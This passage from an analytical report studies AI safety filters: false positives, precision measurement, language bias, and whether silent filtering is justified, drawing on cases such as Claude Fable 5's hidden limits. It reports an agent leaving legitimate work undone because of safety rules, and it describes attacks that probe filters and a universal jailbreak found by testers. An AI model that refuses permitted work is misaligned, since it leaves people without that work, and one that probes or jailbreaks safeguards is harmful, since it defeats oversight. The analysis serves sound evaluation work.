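An agent can react to a visible block if the surrounding code passes it on. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by a team of agents in which one agent, the orchestrator, assigned tasks to the others. In 26 of them, the provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who had labelled these failures mostly blamed one of the other agents. Because the sample included only failed runs, it can't show how often filters cause such failures in general.

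*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters that handle blocks much better. Both check an agent's tool calls as it handles customer service for a simulated shop. When they block a call, they give the agent an explanation and a permitted next step. Each filter ran on 1,242 conversations in which the customer made only legitimate requests.

Tool-Guard applies fixed rules to the proposed action and the shop's records. It blocked actions in 32 of these conversations, and the task had authorised none of those actions. The share of legitimate requests that agents completed rose from 92.70% to 95.64%, so clear and correct blocks may have helped the agents.

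Policy-Guard, which uses a language model to judge the whole conversation, blocked something in 307 conversations. It stopped authorised calls 322 times. In 175 of those cases, it let the call through after the agent completed a missing step, such as asking the customer to confirm. It never approved the other 147, which occurred in 101 conversations, and 100 of those conversations failed. The agents knew about every block and had an explanation for it, but they still failed because the filter was wrong and they couldn't overrule it. Overall, agents completed 85.91% of legitimate requests, fewer than with no filter.

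Agents can also overreact to a visible rule. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2027) gave a coding agent written safety rules that told it what to avoid but blocked nothing. Each task included one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, among legitimate work. Reviewers compared 300 runs with the rules against runs without them and found that the rules had prevented bad behaviour in 129. In 100 of those, the agent lost no legitimate work. But in 55 of the 300 runs, it left legitimate work undone because of the rules, and in 26 of these the rules did not improve safety. The share of runs in which the agent finished all the legitimate work fell from 49.0% to 42.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

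Disclosing a removal can therefore correct the agent's claims without changing the filter's decision. If the archive search had reported that a filter was holding back one complaint about the playground, the agent could have written "one complaint withheld" instead of "none". Dip's results suggest that the city should enforce this in code rather than leave it to the agent. But the agent still couldn't read the complaint, and the playground would stay near the bottom of the list until someone with the authority to release the complaint had read it.

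## Measuring how often a filter is wrong

The weedkiller complaint was one false positive. To judge the filter that dropped it, the city needs to know how many others there were. Suppose 1,000 of the month's 100,000 messages are harmful, and the filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 98,010 | 98,110 |
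| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The filter's precision is 900 / 1,890, or about 48%, so about 52% of the messages it dropped were harmless. Yet it made the right decision on 98.9% of all messages. A filter that never dropped anything would be right on 99.0%, so overall accuracy is nearly useless here.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of messages that are harmful. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, gives the formula. If π is the base rate, TPR the share of harmful items that the filter catches and FPR the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, then

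precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The same filter would have a precision of 91% if one message in ten were harmful, but 8% if one in a thousand were. In the image study, at a base rate of 1%, a combination of detectors had a precision of 12.8%, compared with 56.5% for a single detector, because the combination flagged 9.4 times as large a share of the harmless images. A supplier's precision figure therefore means little without the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes that tests of defences against deepfake fraud always report both figures.

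The example may also overstate how many harmful messages the filter would catch. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a safety classifier set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless items caught only 40.0% of harmful ones. When the model reasoned before answering, its overall accuracy improved, but it caught just 13.8% of harmful items at the same 1% rate. If the city's filter caught 40% of harmful messages, it would drop 400 harmful messages and 990 harmless ones, for a precision of 29%.

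### Several filters in a row

Suppose three such filters check every message, and their errors are independent. A harmless message passes all three with probability 0.99³, or 97.0%, so the city loses about 3% of its harmless messages.

| Filter | Harmful messages stopped | Harmless messages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 990 |
| Second | 90 | 980 |
| Third | 9 | 970 |

The third filter stops more than 100 harmless messages for each harmful one, because the first two have left it so little to catch. (In the city's pipeline the later filters check documents and draft replies instead of the message, but a wrong decision at any of them can still spoil the case.)

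If a filter inspects each of 50 steps in an agent's task and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To keep that chance below 5%, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless step in a thousand.

However, errors are rarely independent. Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives limits that hold regardless of how the errors of several filters are related. The chance that at least one filter wrongly blocks an item is between the highest individual rate and the sum of the rates. This range is 1% to 3% for the city's three filters and 1% to 50% for the 50-step task.

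At the low end, all three filters make their mistakes on the same messages. They block fewer harmless messages as a result, but if they also miss the same threats, together they catch 900 harmful messages, the same number as one filter would. Correlated mistakes also affect some agents much more than others. An agent working on the weedkiller case might be blocked from every toxicology document while an agent booking pothole repairs is never blocked, so the 39% figure doesn't describe what either one experiences.

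The 39% figure is also accurate only if a block doesn't change what the agent does next. Ray tested this in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which attackers plant instructions for agents to find. In 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without a strict filter, but five succeeded only with it, because the blocks had led the agent to act differently. In a larger set of runs, the filter blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls. On the office tasks, the agent completed 26.4% without the filter and 16.3% with it, and no attack succeeded in either case. Operators should therefore count wrong decisions and also compare how many tasks the agent finishes with the filter on and off.

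### Why a silent filter hides its own errors

A case officer who opens a threat that the city's filter let through can report it, but nobody reports a harmless complaint that the filter dropped. The operator therefore hears about false negatives and almost never about false positives. If the operator adjusts the threshold in response to these reports, the filter will keep getting stricter, and the falling number of reports will look like progress.

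The figures on a typical dashboard don't correct this. The city's filter drops 1.89% of messages, and that figure would be the same whether all of the dropped messages were harmful or none were. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. It warns that block rates, and disagreements between old and new versions of a filter, show where to look but are not error rates. Measuring an error rate requires examples with known labels or independent judgements of a sample. Overturn rates also mislead, because people can't appeal a decision they never learned about.

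A filter also cannot be used to measure its own error rate. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) used the same classifier to block content and to score the results, and acknowledges that any consistent mistake by the classifier would affect both.

### Labelling a sample of dropped messages

The remedy is to keep the dropped messages and have people label a random sample of them. Suppose the city draws 400 of the 1,890 and the labellers find 190 harmful and 210 harmless. The estimated precision is 47.5%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

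1.96 × √(0.475 × 0.525 / 400) = 0.049, or about five percentage points.

The true figure probably lies between 43% and 52%. With 100 labels the margin would be ten points, and cutting it from five points to two and a half would take 1,600 labels. The margin depends mainly on the number of labels, so a city with ten times the mail would still need only about 400 for a five-point margin.

The city can use the same labels to estimate the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages that the filter dropped. If 52.5% of the dropped messages were harmless, the filter wrongly dropped about 990, give or take 90. Nearly all the messages that passed were harmless, so the city can put the total number of harmless messages at roughly 99,000 without labelling any that passed. Dividing 990 by 99,000 gives a false-positive rate of 1.0%, with a range of 0.9% to 1.1%.

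The sample has to be random. If labellers check only messages that somebody asked about, they will miss errors that nobody noticed. They also shouldn't know what the filter decided, which the city can arrange by mixing in some messages that passed. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used blind labelling for this reason when it checked a classifier that sorts reports of AI security incidents. The classifier's precision ranged from 93% in one category to 13% in another. The city should sample each category separately, because reporting only an average of 48% could hide the difference between an accurate spam check and a very inaccurate threat check.

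AI can do some of the labelling. At Uber, a stronger model labels each sampled interaction without seeing the filter's decision. Reviewers then settle the cases where the two disagree. They also review a sample of the cases where the two agree, because the model and the filter can both be wrong about the same message.

### Looking for harm that got through

The same method works badly on messages that passed. Only 100 of the 98,110 are harmful, about one in a thousand, so two out of three random samples of 400 would contain none. Finding none would still be compatible with as many as 730 missed messages, which would mean the filter catches 55% of harmful messages instead of 90%. To find ten harmful messages, the city would have to label about 10,000.

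Labelling mistakes make this worse. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of harmless messages as harmful, a sample of 400 will contain about four such errors, ten times the expected number of messages that are actually harmful.

Sampling by score is more efficient because a filter's misses tend to have scores just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and 2,000 of the passed messages scored between 0.5 and 0.8. If 70 of the 100 missed messages are in that band, a random sample of 400 from it should contain about 14 of them. Each sampled message represents five in the band, so the estimate for the band is 14 × 5 = 70 misses, give or take about 30.

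The other 96,110 messages need their own sample. If that sample also has 400 messages, each represents about 240. It will probably contain none of the 30 remaining threats, and finding one would add about 240 to the estimate. Sampling by score works for near misses but not for harmful messages that the filter scores as clearly safe. To find those, the city has to rely on reports from case officers and on test messages it plants itself.

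### What tests of current filters found

At least one commercial product has error rates close to those in the example. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, which screens text for fraud, bullying and other harms. On 1,410 English test cases, it caught 88.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones. The software company ImproveIT Solutions paid for the study. AI models wrote all the cases, and most of the harmless ones were deliberately difficult, such as a bank's genuine fraud warning.

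Tuzhykov's results also show how small test sets can mislead. In three of the six categories, the product flagged no harmless English text, but each category had only about 115 harmless English cases, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. For those categories, Tuzhykov's cautious estimate of precision at a base rate of 1% is about 20%, even though the measured precision was 100%.

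The other results vary widely:

| Filter | Tested on | Harmless items stopped | Harmful items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuteliq Detect | English test cases | 1.3% | 88.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60 agent tool calls | 9% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 132 AgentDojo instructions | 10% | 54% |
| StepGuard | Agent safety test sets | 21.6% | 86.4% |
| Persona Guardrail | Uber's own test set | 3.6% | 95.3% |
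| Persona Guardrail | Uber's live traffic | Below 1% | Above 98% |

Ray ran Llama Guard 3, a content filter from Meta, on two test sets. Its false-block rate barely changed between them, but the share of harmful items it caught fell from 85% to 54%. Meta built it to recognise harmful content, which an instruction to send data to the wrong person may not contain. Both sets are small, so the 10% false-block rate represents about ten harmless instructions. If these rates held for the city's mail, the filter would stop 9,900 harmless messages a month, and only 5% of what it stopped would be harmful.

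StepGuard checks an agent's actions before they run. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, went through all 307 of its false positives by hand and assigned each a main cause:

- In 134 (43.6%), the agent had used a sensitive tool for a legitimate purpose.
- In 79 (25.7%), the agent had met something suspicious and dealt with it safely.
- In 64 (20.8%), the work was merely inefficient or off the point.
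- The other 30 included authorised actions that affected outside systems or covered a broad area.

The weedkiller complaint belongs with the first two groups, since the filter reacted to the alarming context rather than the resident's request. This kind of analysis shows how to improve the filter. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues added examples of legitimate tool use to the training data, which raised the filter's score on one test set from 69.2 to 75.2, on a measure that combines precision with the share of harm caught.

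Changing what a filter checks can help more than moving its threshold. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied agents that update a database record just after something else has changed. When the change was harmless, a rule that reacted to any change anywhere blocked 100% of updates, and one that reacted only to changes in the record blocked 80%. A rule that checked whether the update was still permitted blocked none. All three rules stopped every unsafe update of the kinds they covered, but the rule that checked permission missed all five hazards that its designers had left out.

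Uber's production figures are the best in the table but the hardest to assess, because Pal and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error for them. On the company's own test set, the false-block rate ranged from 0.8% for a travel agent to 6.4% for a banking agent. The system also rejects 2.1% of live requests for being too long, before they reach the classifier. The length limit may therefore block more legitimate requests than the classifier's errors do. If a city used such a limit, it would mostly affect residents who send long, well-documented complaints.

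### Why a rate from one test does not carry over

One reason is that some harmless requests are harder to judge. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested a filter that reads both text and images. The share of harmful requests it blocked was 85 to 88 percentage points higher than the share of ordinary harmless requests it blocked. When the harmless requests were designed to look dangerous, the difference shrank to 18 to 23 points. Two text-only filters in the same study blocked none of 100 harmful requests that arrived as images, because the images never reached them. A city that buys a text filter but accepts photographed letters would have the same problem.

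Rates also depend on what the testers count as harmless. Some of Uber's test messages combined a legitimate request with one that the agent should refuse, and the filter blocked 92.2% of these. For the same decisions, the filter's false-block rate is 3.6% if these mixed messages count as ones it should block, and 17.1% if they count as ones it should let through. A city likewise has to decide whether a complaint about a broken streetlight that ends with an insult counts as harmless.

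The sender's role also matters. Tuteliq Detect caught 95.1% of messages from people committing the harm but only 63.6% of third-party reports of harm in progress. The test counted both as messages a moderator should see, though Tuzhykov had not used the settings the product offers for such reports. Much of a city's mail comes from people reporting what somebody else did, so results for perpetrators' messages would be a poor guide to how well a filter handles that mail.

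Finally, a filter's decisions can change. Tuteliq released new versions almost daily during the study, and even with one version, 3.2% of cases got a different decision in at least one of three runs. Tuzhykov advises measuring false positives on one's own traffic.

### Unequal errors between languages and groups

An average can hide a much higher error rate for one group. The leaked Meta figure of 77% for nonviolent Arabic content is ambiguous. The EFF's wording could mean either that 77% of the deleted posts were harmless or that the system deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts. These measures can differ widely, as in the city's example, where the first is 52% and the second is 1%. The first reading is much more plausible, since a platform that deleted most harmless Arabic posts would have had hardly any left.

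Newer measurements define their terms better, but their results differ. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested hate speech filters on harmless sentences written to resemble hateful ones. A word list wrongly flagged 52.7% of these in English but only 4.3% in Arabic, where it also missed all the implied hate. A small AI filter was more consistent across languages, but it wrongly flagged 40–50% of the harmless sentences in ten languages. It also flagged about 65% of counter-speech, which opposes hate and often quotes it. This supports the concern that a city's filter would block complaints from people who quote the abuse they received.

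A filter's error rate can depend as much on dialect as on language. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters on requests to image generators. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell to about 8% for Jamaican English. Another filter missed more harmful content when the request was in dialect.

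*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that, among filters that guard agents, open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much in languages other than English. The models that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. English-only tests revealed neither problem.

In Tuzhykov's comparison, Tuteliq Detect wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless Ukrainian texts and 1.3% of harmless English ones, but the margins of error overlap. On 238 texts that existed in both languages, it did slightly better in Ukrainian. The higher rate may therefore have come from the content of the Ukrainian texts rather than the language.

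If the difference were real, it would be easy to overlook. Suppose one in ten of the city's harmless messages is in Ukrainian. At Tuzhykov's rates, the filter would wrongly drop about 430 of the Ukrainian messages and 1,160 of the English ones. The overall false-positive rate would be an unremarkable 1.6%, but 27% of the wrongly dropped messages would be in Ukrainian.

A general sample of 400 dropped messages won't reliably show the error rate for a small group. If a group accounts for 5% of dropped messages, the sample will contain about 20 of its messages, which gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The city needs a separate sample for each large language group. It usually won't know a sender's dialect or ethnicity, but it can write pairs of test complaints that differ only in language or dialect and compare the filter's decisions.

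The labellers also have to understand the language. The EFF cites a 2025 CDT report that found errors and bias in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired too few people who speak them. If the city also hired too few speakers, its labels could repeat the filter's errors and make the filter look accurate.

### What to report, and how often

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reports on filters that guard agents. It includes the rates of false blocks and misses at the chosen threshold, instead of one score averaged over all thresholds, and a statement of whether the agent can see that a filter blocked it. For the city, a workable set of numbers would be:

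| Number | Value in the example | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Messages checked and dropped, by category | 100,000 and 1,890 | Daily |
| Precision, with its margin of error | 48%, ± 5 points | Monthly |
| False-positive rate | 0.9% to 1.1% | Monthly |
| Harmless cases that any filter stopped | 1% to 3% with three filters | Monthly |
| Missed harm, by score band | About 70 just below the threshold, up to 720 elsewhere | Quarterly |
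| Error rates by language and type of complaint | Separate samples and paired tests | Before launch, then quarterly |
| Agent tasks completed with the filter on and off | From test runs | After every change |

These intervals are a judgement about a city of this size. The EFF calls for regular bias audits but doesn't say how often. A change to the model, the threshold or the rules should trigger new measurements even if none are due yet, because the old ones don't describe the changed filter. Uber first runs a new version on live traffic without letting it act, then lets it act on a limited share, and keeps the old version ready in case the results get worse.

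At a minute per message, one person can label the monthly sample of 400 messages in less than seven hours. It also helps to have a second person label some of the same messages. If two careful readers often disagree about what counts as a threat, the city needs to clarify its rule before trying to improve the filter.

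## Deciding whether a filter may act silently

Of the 1,890 messages that the city's filter drops each month, about 990 are harmless. If the city notified every sender, the senders of the harmless ones could call or write again. The senders of the other 900 would also learn that they had been blocked, and some would use that to get their next message through. Whether silence is justified depends on what each group would do with a notice.

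### The case for silence

The main argument for silent filtering is that it makes probing harder. In probing, an attacker sends many versions of a forbidden request and uses each result to choose the next version. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, explains that many automated attacks depend on finding out whether each attempt worked, which a notice reveals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published an attack on Anthropic's classifiers that improves its prompts in this way. If the model gives a slightly worse answer instead of a notice, the attacker has to judge the quality of every answer, which is slower and less reliable.

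A filter that acts silently may also block fewer harmless requests. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that when attackers can find the exact edge of a filter, the provider has to block a wide margin of harmless requests around the harmful ones, or a small change of wording would be enough to get through. A hidden filter can use a narrower margin because attackers don't know where its edge is.

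Spammers are a simpler case. A spammer who gets an error message opens a new account, while one who hears nothing may keep writing posts that nobody sees for weeks. Silent filtering works only until the spammer uses a second account to check whether the post is visible.

Notices also take up attention. The city's filter drops about 63 messages a day, and if each one produced an alert, case officers would soon stop reading the alerts. That is a good reason to send staff a daily summary instead, but it doesn't justify leaving senders uninformed, since most of them would get only one notice.

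### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with both visible and hidden safeguards. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said Fable 5 would redirect requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

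The system card, a 319-page safety document, added a fourth subject that the announcement left out, the development of frontier language models. This includes work such as building training systems or designing chips for the models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and users would see no sign of it.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The company planned to weaken the answers by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

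The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still explains why Anthropic restricts this work at all. Anthropic fears speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, but the companies it most wants to stop are also the most willing to break those terms.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, as reported by Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. That complaint would apply just as well to a visible block. Other objections were specifically about silence:

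- **Users couldn't interpret a bad answer.** Jonathon Ready, a developer who had trained a small ranking model for his travel app, wrote that he would have no way to tell whether Claude was confused, his problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had applied. He made the point in a post whose title sums it up, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026).
- **Nobody could report a false positive.** *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* credits users' complaints with making Anthropic's earlier filters more precise. Without them, the company would also have less reason to fix errors, and the filter's scope could grow unnoticed.
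- **People outside the target stayed away.** The same essay describes AI safety researchers who couldn't work out whether their projects counted as frontier development and so hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had not simply added another classifier to downgrade these requests, as it had for the other subjects.

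Within two days, Anthropic changed the policy so that flagged requests would go visibly to Opus 4.8 and programs would receive a reason for the refusal. The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation of its original choice. According to the statement, visible safeguards take time to build because attackers can probe them, so they have to be robust. Invisible safeguards can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

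This explanation helps with a puzzle the essay raised. If silence makes a filter harder to beat, a provider should want it most for cyberattacks and biological weapons, yet Anthropic used visible fallbacks for both. By the company's own account, silence let it launch sooner on a subject for which it had no robust visible filter ready, which is a much weaker justification than security.

### What visibility cost

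An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives after the change while the company refined its classifiers. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported a possible example, in which a check of the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper was switched to Opus 4.8. The commenter said the work was good enough that they would not have noticed the switch without being told. Anthropic has not published error rates for the hidden and visible versions, so outsiders cannot tell how much narrower the hidden one was.

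The safeguards on Fable 5 suggest that a visible filter can be much broader than a hidden one. According to the launch announcement, which Interconnects quotes, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback from the visible safeguards. The hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic. This comparison is rough because the two figures use different units and cover different subjects.

A fallback also harms users less than a refusal does. In Anthropic's test of coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for the same underlying model without those safeguards and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. The fallback erased roughly two-thirds of the underlying model's advantage over Opus 4.8, though users could at least see which answers came from the older model.

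Broad visible filters can also become narrower after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Two months later, after experts had commented on a more detailed set of rules, it retrained the classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of the next version, Fable 5.1, could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Visible mistakes were costing Anthropic business, which gave it a much stronger reason to reduce them than hidden mistakes would have.

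Mowshowitz accepts that the hidden version disrupted the model's output the least, but still thinks it was a serious error. He compares a silent filter that affects 0.03% of queries with a visible one that affects ten times as many. He thinks the silent filter does more damage if it makes people worry about 3% of their queries and suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. The 3% is his guess, but the same kind of suspicion was behind the 96.6% of shadowban checks on Reddit that found no shadowban.

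He also points out, correctly, that every major AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects in ways that users can't see. This makes a rule against all hidden limits impractical. But Anthropic's safeguard applied to particular requests that the model could otherwise have handled well, unlike a general limit on what the model could do. A user who had seen good work on Monday could get deliberately poor work on Tuesday.

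The hidden methods also carried a technical risk. Anthropic says it found during development that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. A customer who ran into such a failure would have had no reason to connect it with a filter.

Whether a narrow hidden filter is less harmful than a broad visible one depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the city could replace its visible filter, which wrongly stops 990 messages a month, with a hidden one that wrongly stops only 100. Suppose also that everyone who gets a notice writes again successfully. The hidden filter does less harm only if losing a message without knowing it harms a resident less than 9.9 times as much as having to write again. That is probably true for a message about a pothole that somebody else will report. Ray Kennedy, however, could have rewritten his emailed planning objection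 in Rochdale in minutes, and because it was lost he had no say in the decision.

### An unannounced switch in Codex

Users have also complained about a fallback that they say nobody announced. In February 2026, a paying customer of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed that it had suddenly slowed down and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logs and found that an older model, GPT-5.2, had produced a response in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. The customer's post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), includes the log entry. In a later comment, a user reported that the problem came back even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

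The log entry is good evidence that the older model answered at least one request, but it doesn't show why. A safety filter, a shortage of capacity or a fault could have caused the switch.

OpenAI had described such a filter a week earlier, on 5 February, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). According to the card, the company monitors conversations for dangerous cybersecurity work and routes "some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". The passages on routing don't mention notifying the user. The card confirms that OpenAI used fallbacks for safety, but because it predates the complaint, it can't confirm that one occurred in this case.

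The monitor first uses a quick classifier to pick out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model then decides whether it is dangerous. The card reports that, on a set of deliberately difficult examples, the slower model's precision was 37.1% for users' prompts and 24.1% for the assistant's responses. Nearly two-thirds of the prompts it flagged therefore did not belong in the dangerous categories. The figures would probably be better on ordinary traffic, which contains many easier cases. OpenAI chose to catch as much dangerous activity as possible and acknowledges that the monitor will sometimes block low-risk work. Notices matter more for a filter tuned this way than for most, because many of the people it affects have done nothing wrong.

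The Codex customer could investigate because the response record included the model's name. Fable 5's original safeguard would have left no such clue, because Fable 5 itself would have written the weakened answer.

### Does secrecy stop attackers?

Visible filters can be hard to break. Anthropic concludes that breaking Fable 5's visible cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". According to Mowshowitz, about 2,000 private submissions from people trying to break them produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly any forbidden request. The safeguards are hard to break partly because they are broad. They catch so much cybersecurity work that Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks, which supports Anthropic's claim that a visible filter has to be broader.

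OpenAI's monitor was less robust. AISI tested a version that blocked dangerous prompts and answers, and in about ten hours of manual work found a universal jailbreak that usually succeeded if the attacker could retry up to 200 times. This is evidence that repeated attempts help attackers, as the argument about probing predicts. But none of these tests compared visible and hidden versions of the same filter, so they don't show how much longer AISI would have needed if the filter had been hidden.

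Readers of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* disagreed about how easily people could recognise a deliberately weakened answer. One argued that a foreign government would learn to do so within a few hours, while ordinary users would never find out. Another doubted that anyone who had never seen the model's full-strength work could learn so easily. That doubt is reasonable for subtle weakening, but the first reader is right about most other silent actions, because a sender can test for them from outside. Someone who sends bulk mail to a city can include a harmless question and see whether it gets an answer, but a resident with one complaint about a playground has little reason to run such a test.

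Secrecy works best against attackers who can't easily check the result and have no second account for comparison, and professional abusers are the least likely to be in that position.

### Does secrecy deter anyone, or protect readers?

Platforms that hide offensive posts often hope to improve people's behaviour as well as their feeds. The two Nextdoor trials tested whether that happens. They cut views of offensive comments by 12% and of offensive posts by 95%. In the second trial, views of offensive comments were also about 70% lower in the filtered group than in the other group.

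People who saw far less offensive content wrote just as much of it themselves. Of the 24 further measures that Grüning and Katsaros checked across the two trials, the filters had a statistically significant effect on only one, the average toxicity of the comments people viewed, which fell by 4.8% in the filtered group and 2.6% in the other. Hiding toxic comments would be expected to lower that average directly, so the drop isn't a sign that anyone behaved better. The trials were large enough to detect very small effects, but they measured only what people did on the site, not how they felt about it.

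These results are strong evidence that silent filtering protects readers. They also show that people don't become politer when they see less rudeness. They are weak evidence about deterrence, however, because Nextdoor randomised readers and not authors.

The earlier Facebook study that Grüning and Katsaros describe, by Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), did track commenters. It found a deterrent effect when Facebook removed comments with a notice, but not when it quietly hid them.

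Grüning and Katsaros think the notice caused the difference, but removal also differs from hiding in other ways, and Facebook did not assign the two at random. A better test would hide comments the same way for everyone and notify a random half of the commenters. Grüning and Katsaros call for trials of this kind.

If an operator wants to change how senders behave, filtering silently defeats that aim, since the only evidence of a deterrent effect comes from removals with a notice. If the aim is to protect the reader, notifying the sender doesn't weaken that protection unless the sender uses the notice to get past the filter. The Facebook result suggests that ordinary people more often respond to a notice by following the rules, but it can't show how professional spammers respond.

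### The precedent in email

Email engineers have faced this choice for decades. Under RFC 5321, the 2008 technical standard for passing mail between servers, a server should normally either deliver a message or report that it couldn't. The standard permits silent dropping only when there is very high confidence that a message is seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate, because careless use would undermine trust in email.

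Email allows exceptions for good reason. Spam often carries a forged return address, so a notice would go to a stranger who never sent the message. Servers can often avoid this problem by refusing a message while the sending server is still connected. The sending server must then tell its own user, and no notice goes to the forged address. The city could set its first filter to refuse obvious spam this way.

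The standard doesn't define "very high confidence", but a simple calculation shows why it matters. Let p be the filter's precision. Suppose a notice would help a share q of harmful senders get through, each doing harm H, and would help a share r of wrongly filtered people put things right, each avoiding a loss L. Per dropped message, silence prevents more harm than it causes if

p × q × H > (1 − p) × r × L.

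Suppose a notice would help one in ten harmful senders and half of the people whose messages were wrongly filtered (q = 0.1 and r = 0.5). The table shows how much harm a message that gets through must do, relative to the loss from a harmless message disappearing, for silence to be worthwhile.

| Precision | Harm needed, as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|
| 48% (the city's filter) | 5.5 |
| 90% | 0.56 |
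| 99% | 0.05 |
| 99.9% | 0.005 |

With a precision of 48%, silent filtering is justified only if a harmful message is more than five times as bad as a lost complaint. With a precision of 99.9%, it is justified even if the message is only one two-hundredth as bad. If an advert that reaches a case officer does a hundredth of the harm of a lost complaint, the filter needs a precision of about 99.8% to justify acting silently.

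The formula omits two reasons not to filter silently. Hidden filtering creates suspicion among people it never affected, and the operator no longer receives error reports. The formula also omits a reason to filter silently, since a hidden filter could be narrower than a visible one.

### A procedure for deciding

An operator can answer the following questions separately for each category a filter covers, because the answers differ greatly for spam, threats and personal data.

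1. **Is there an adversary who would use the notice?** This means somebody who gains from getting through, can try repeatedly and couldn't easily discover the block without being told. If there isn't, the operator should give notice, and the remaining questions don't arise.
2. **How much harm would the adversary do by getting through?** The relevant harm is the extra harm that a notice would make possible. The filter prevents the rest whether or not it is silent.
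3. **How precise is the filter?** The operator should use a figure measured on its own traffic, and the lower end of the margin of error. If nobody has measured the precision, the operator has no basis for claiming very high confidence.
4. **What would a wrongly filtered person lose?** The loss is larger if there is a deadline, if nobody else will send the same information, or if the person has no other way to find out in time.
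5. **Would a delayed or partial notice be enough?** A partial notice tells people that a filter stopped their message but not which words or rule caused it. The operator could also notify someone other than the sender, such as a case officer who can release the message.

A filter may act silently only if there is a real adversary, giving notice would do more harm than silence does to people who are wrongly filtered, and no lesser form of secrecy would work.

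The last question rules out silence more often than one might expect, because attackers need fast and detailed feedback, while most residents can manage with less. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 attempts, each based on the result of the one before. The attack takes 50 minutes if each result arrives in three seconds, but almost three years if results arrive once a day. An attacker with many accounts can shorten this considerably by trying several versions at once, so a delay slows probing but doesn't stop it. A day's delay is harmless for most residents, but the operator has to make sure that each notice arrives before any deadline for the matter the person was writing about.

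A partial notice gives the attacker more information than a delayed one because it still confirms that an attempt failed. But it can go out immediately, which usually outweighs the lost secrecy when a message concerns something urgent.

### A spam message

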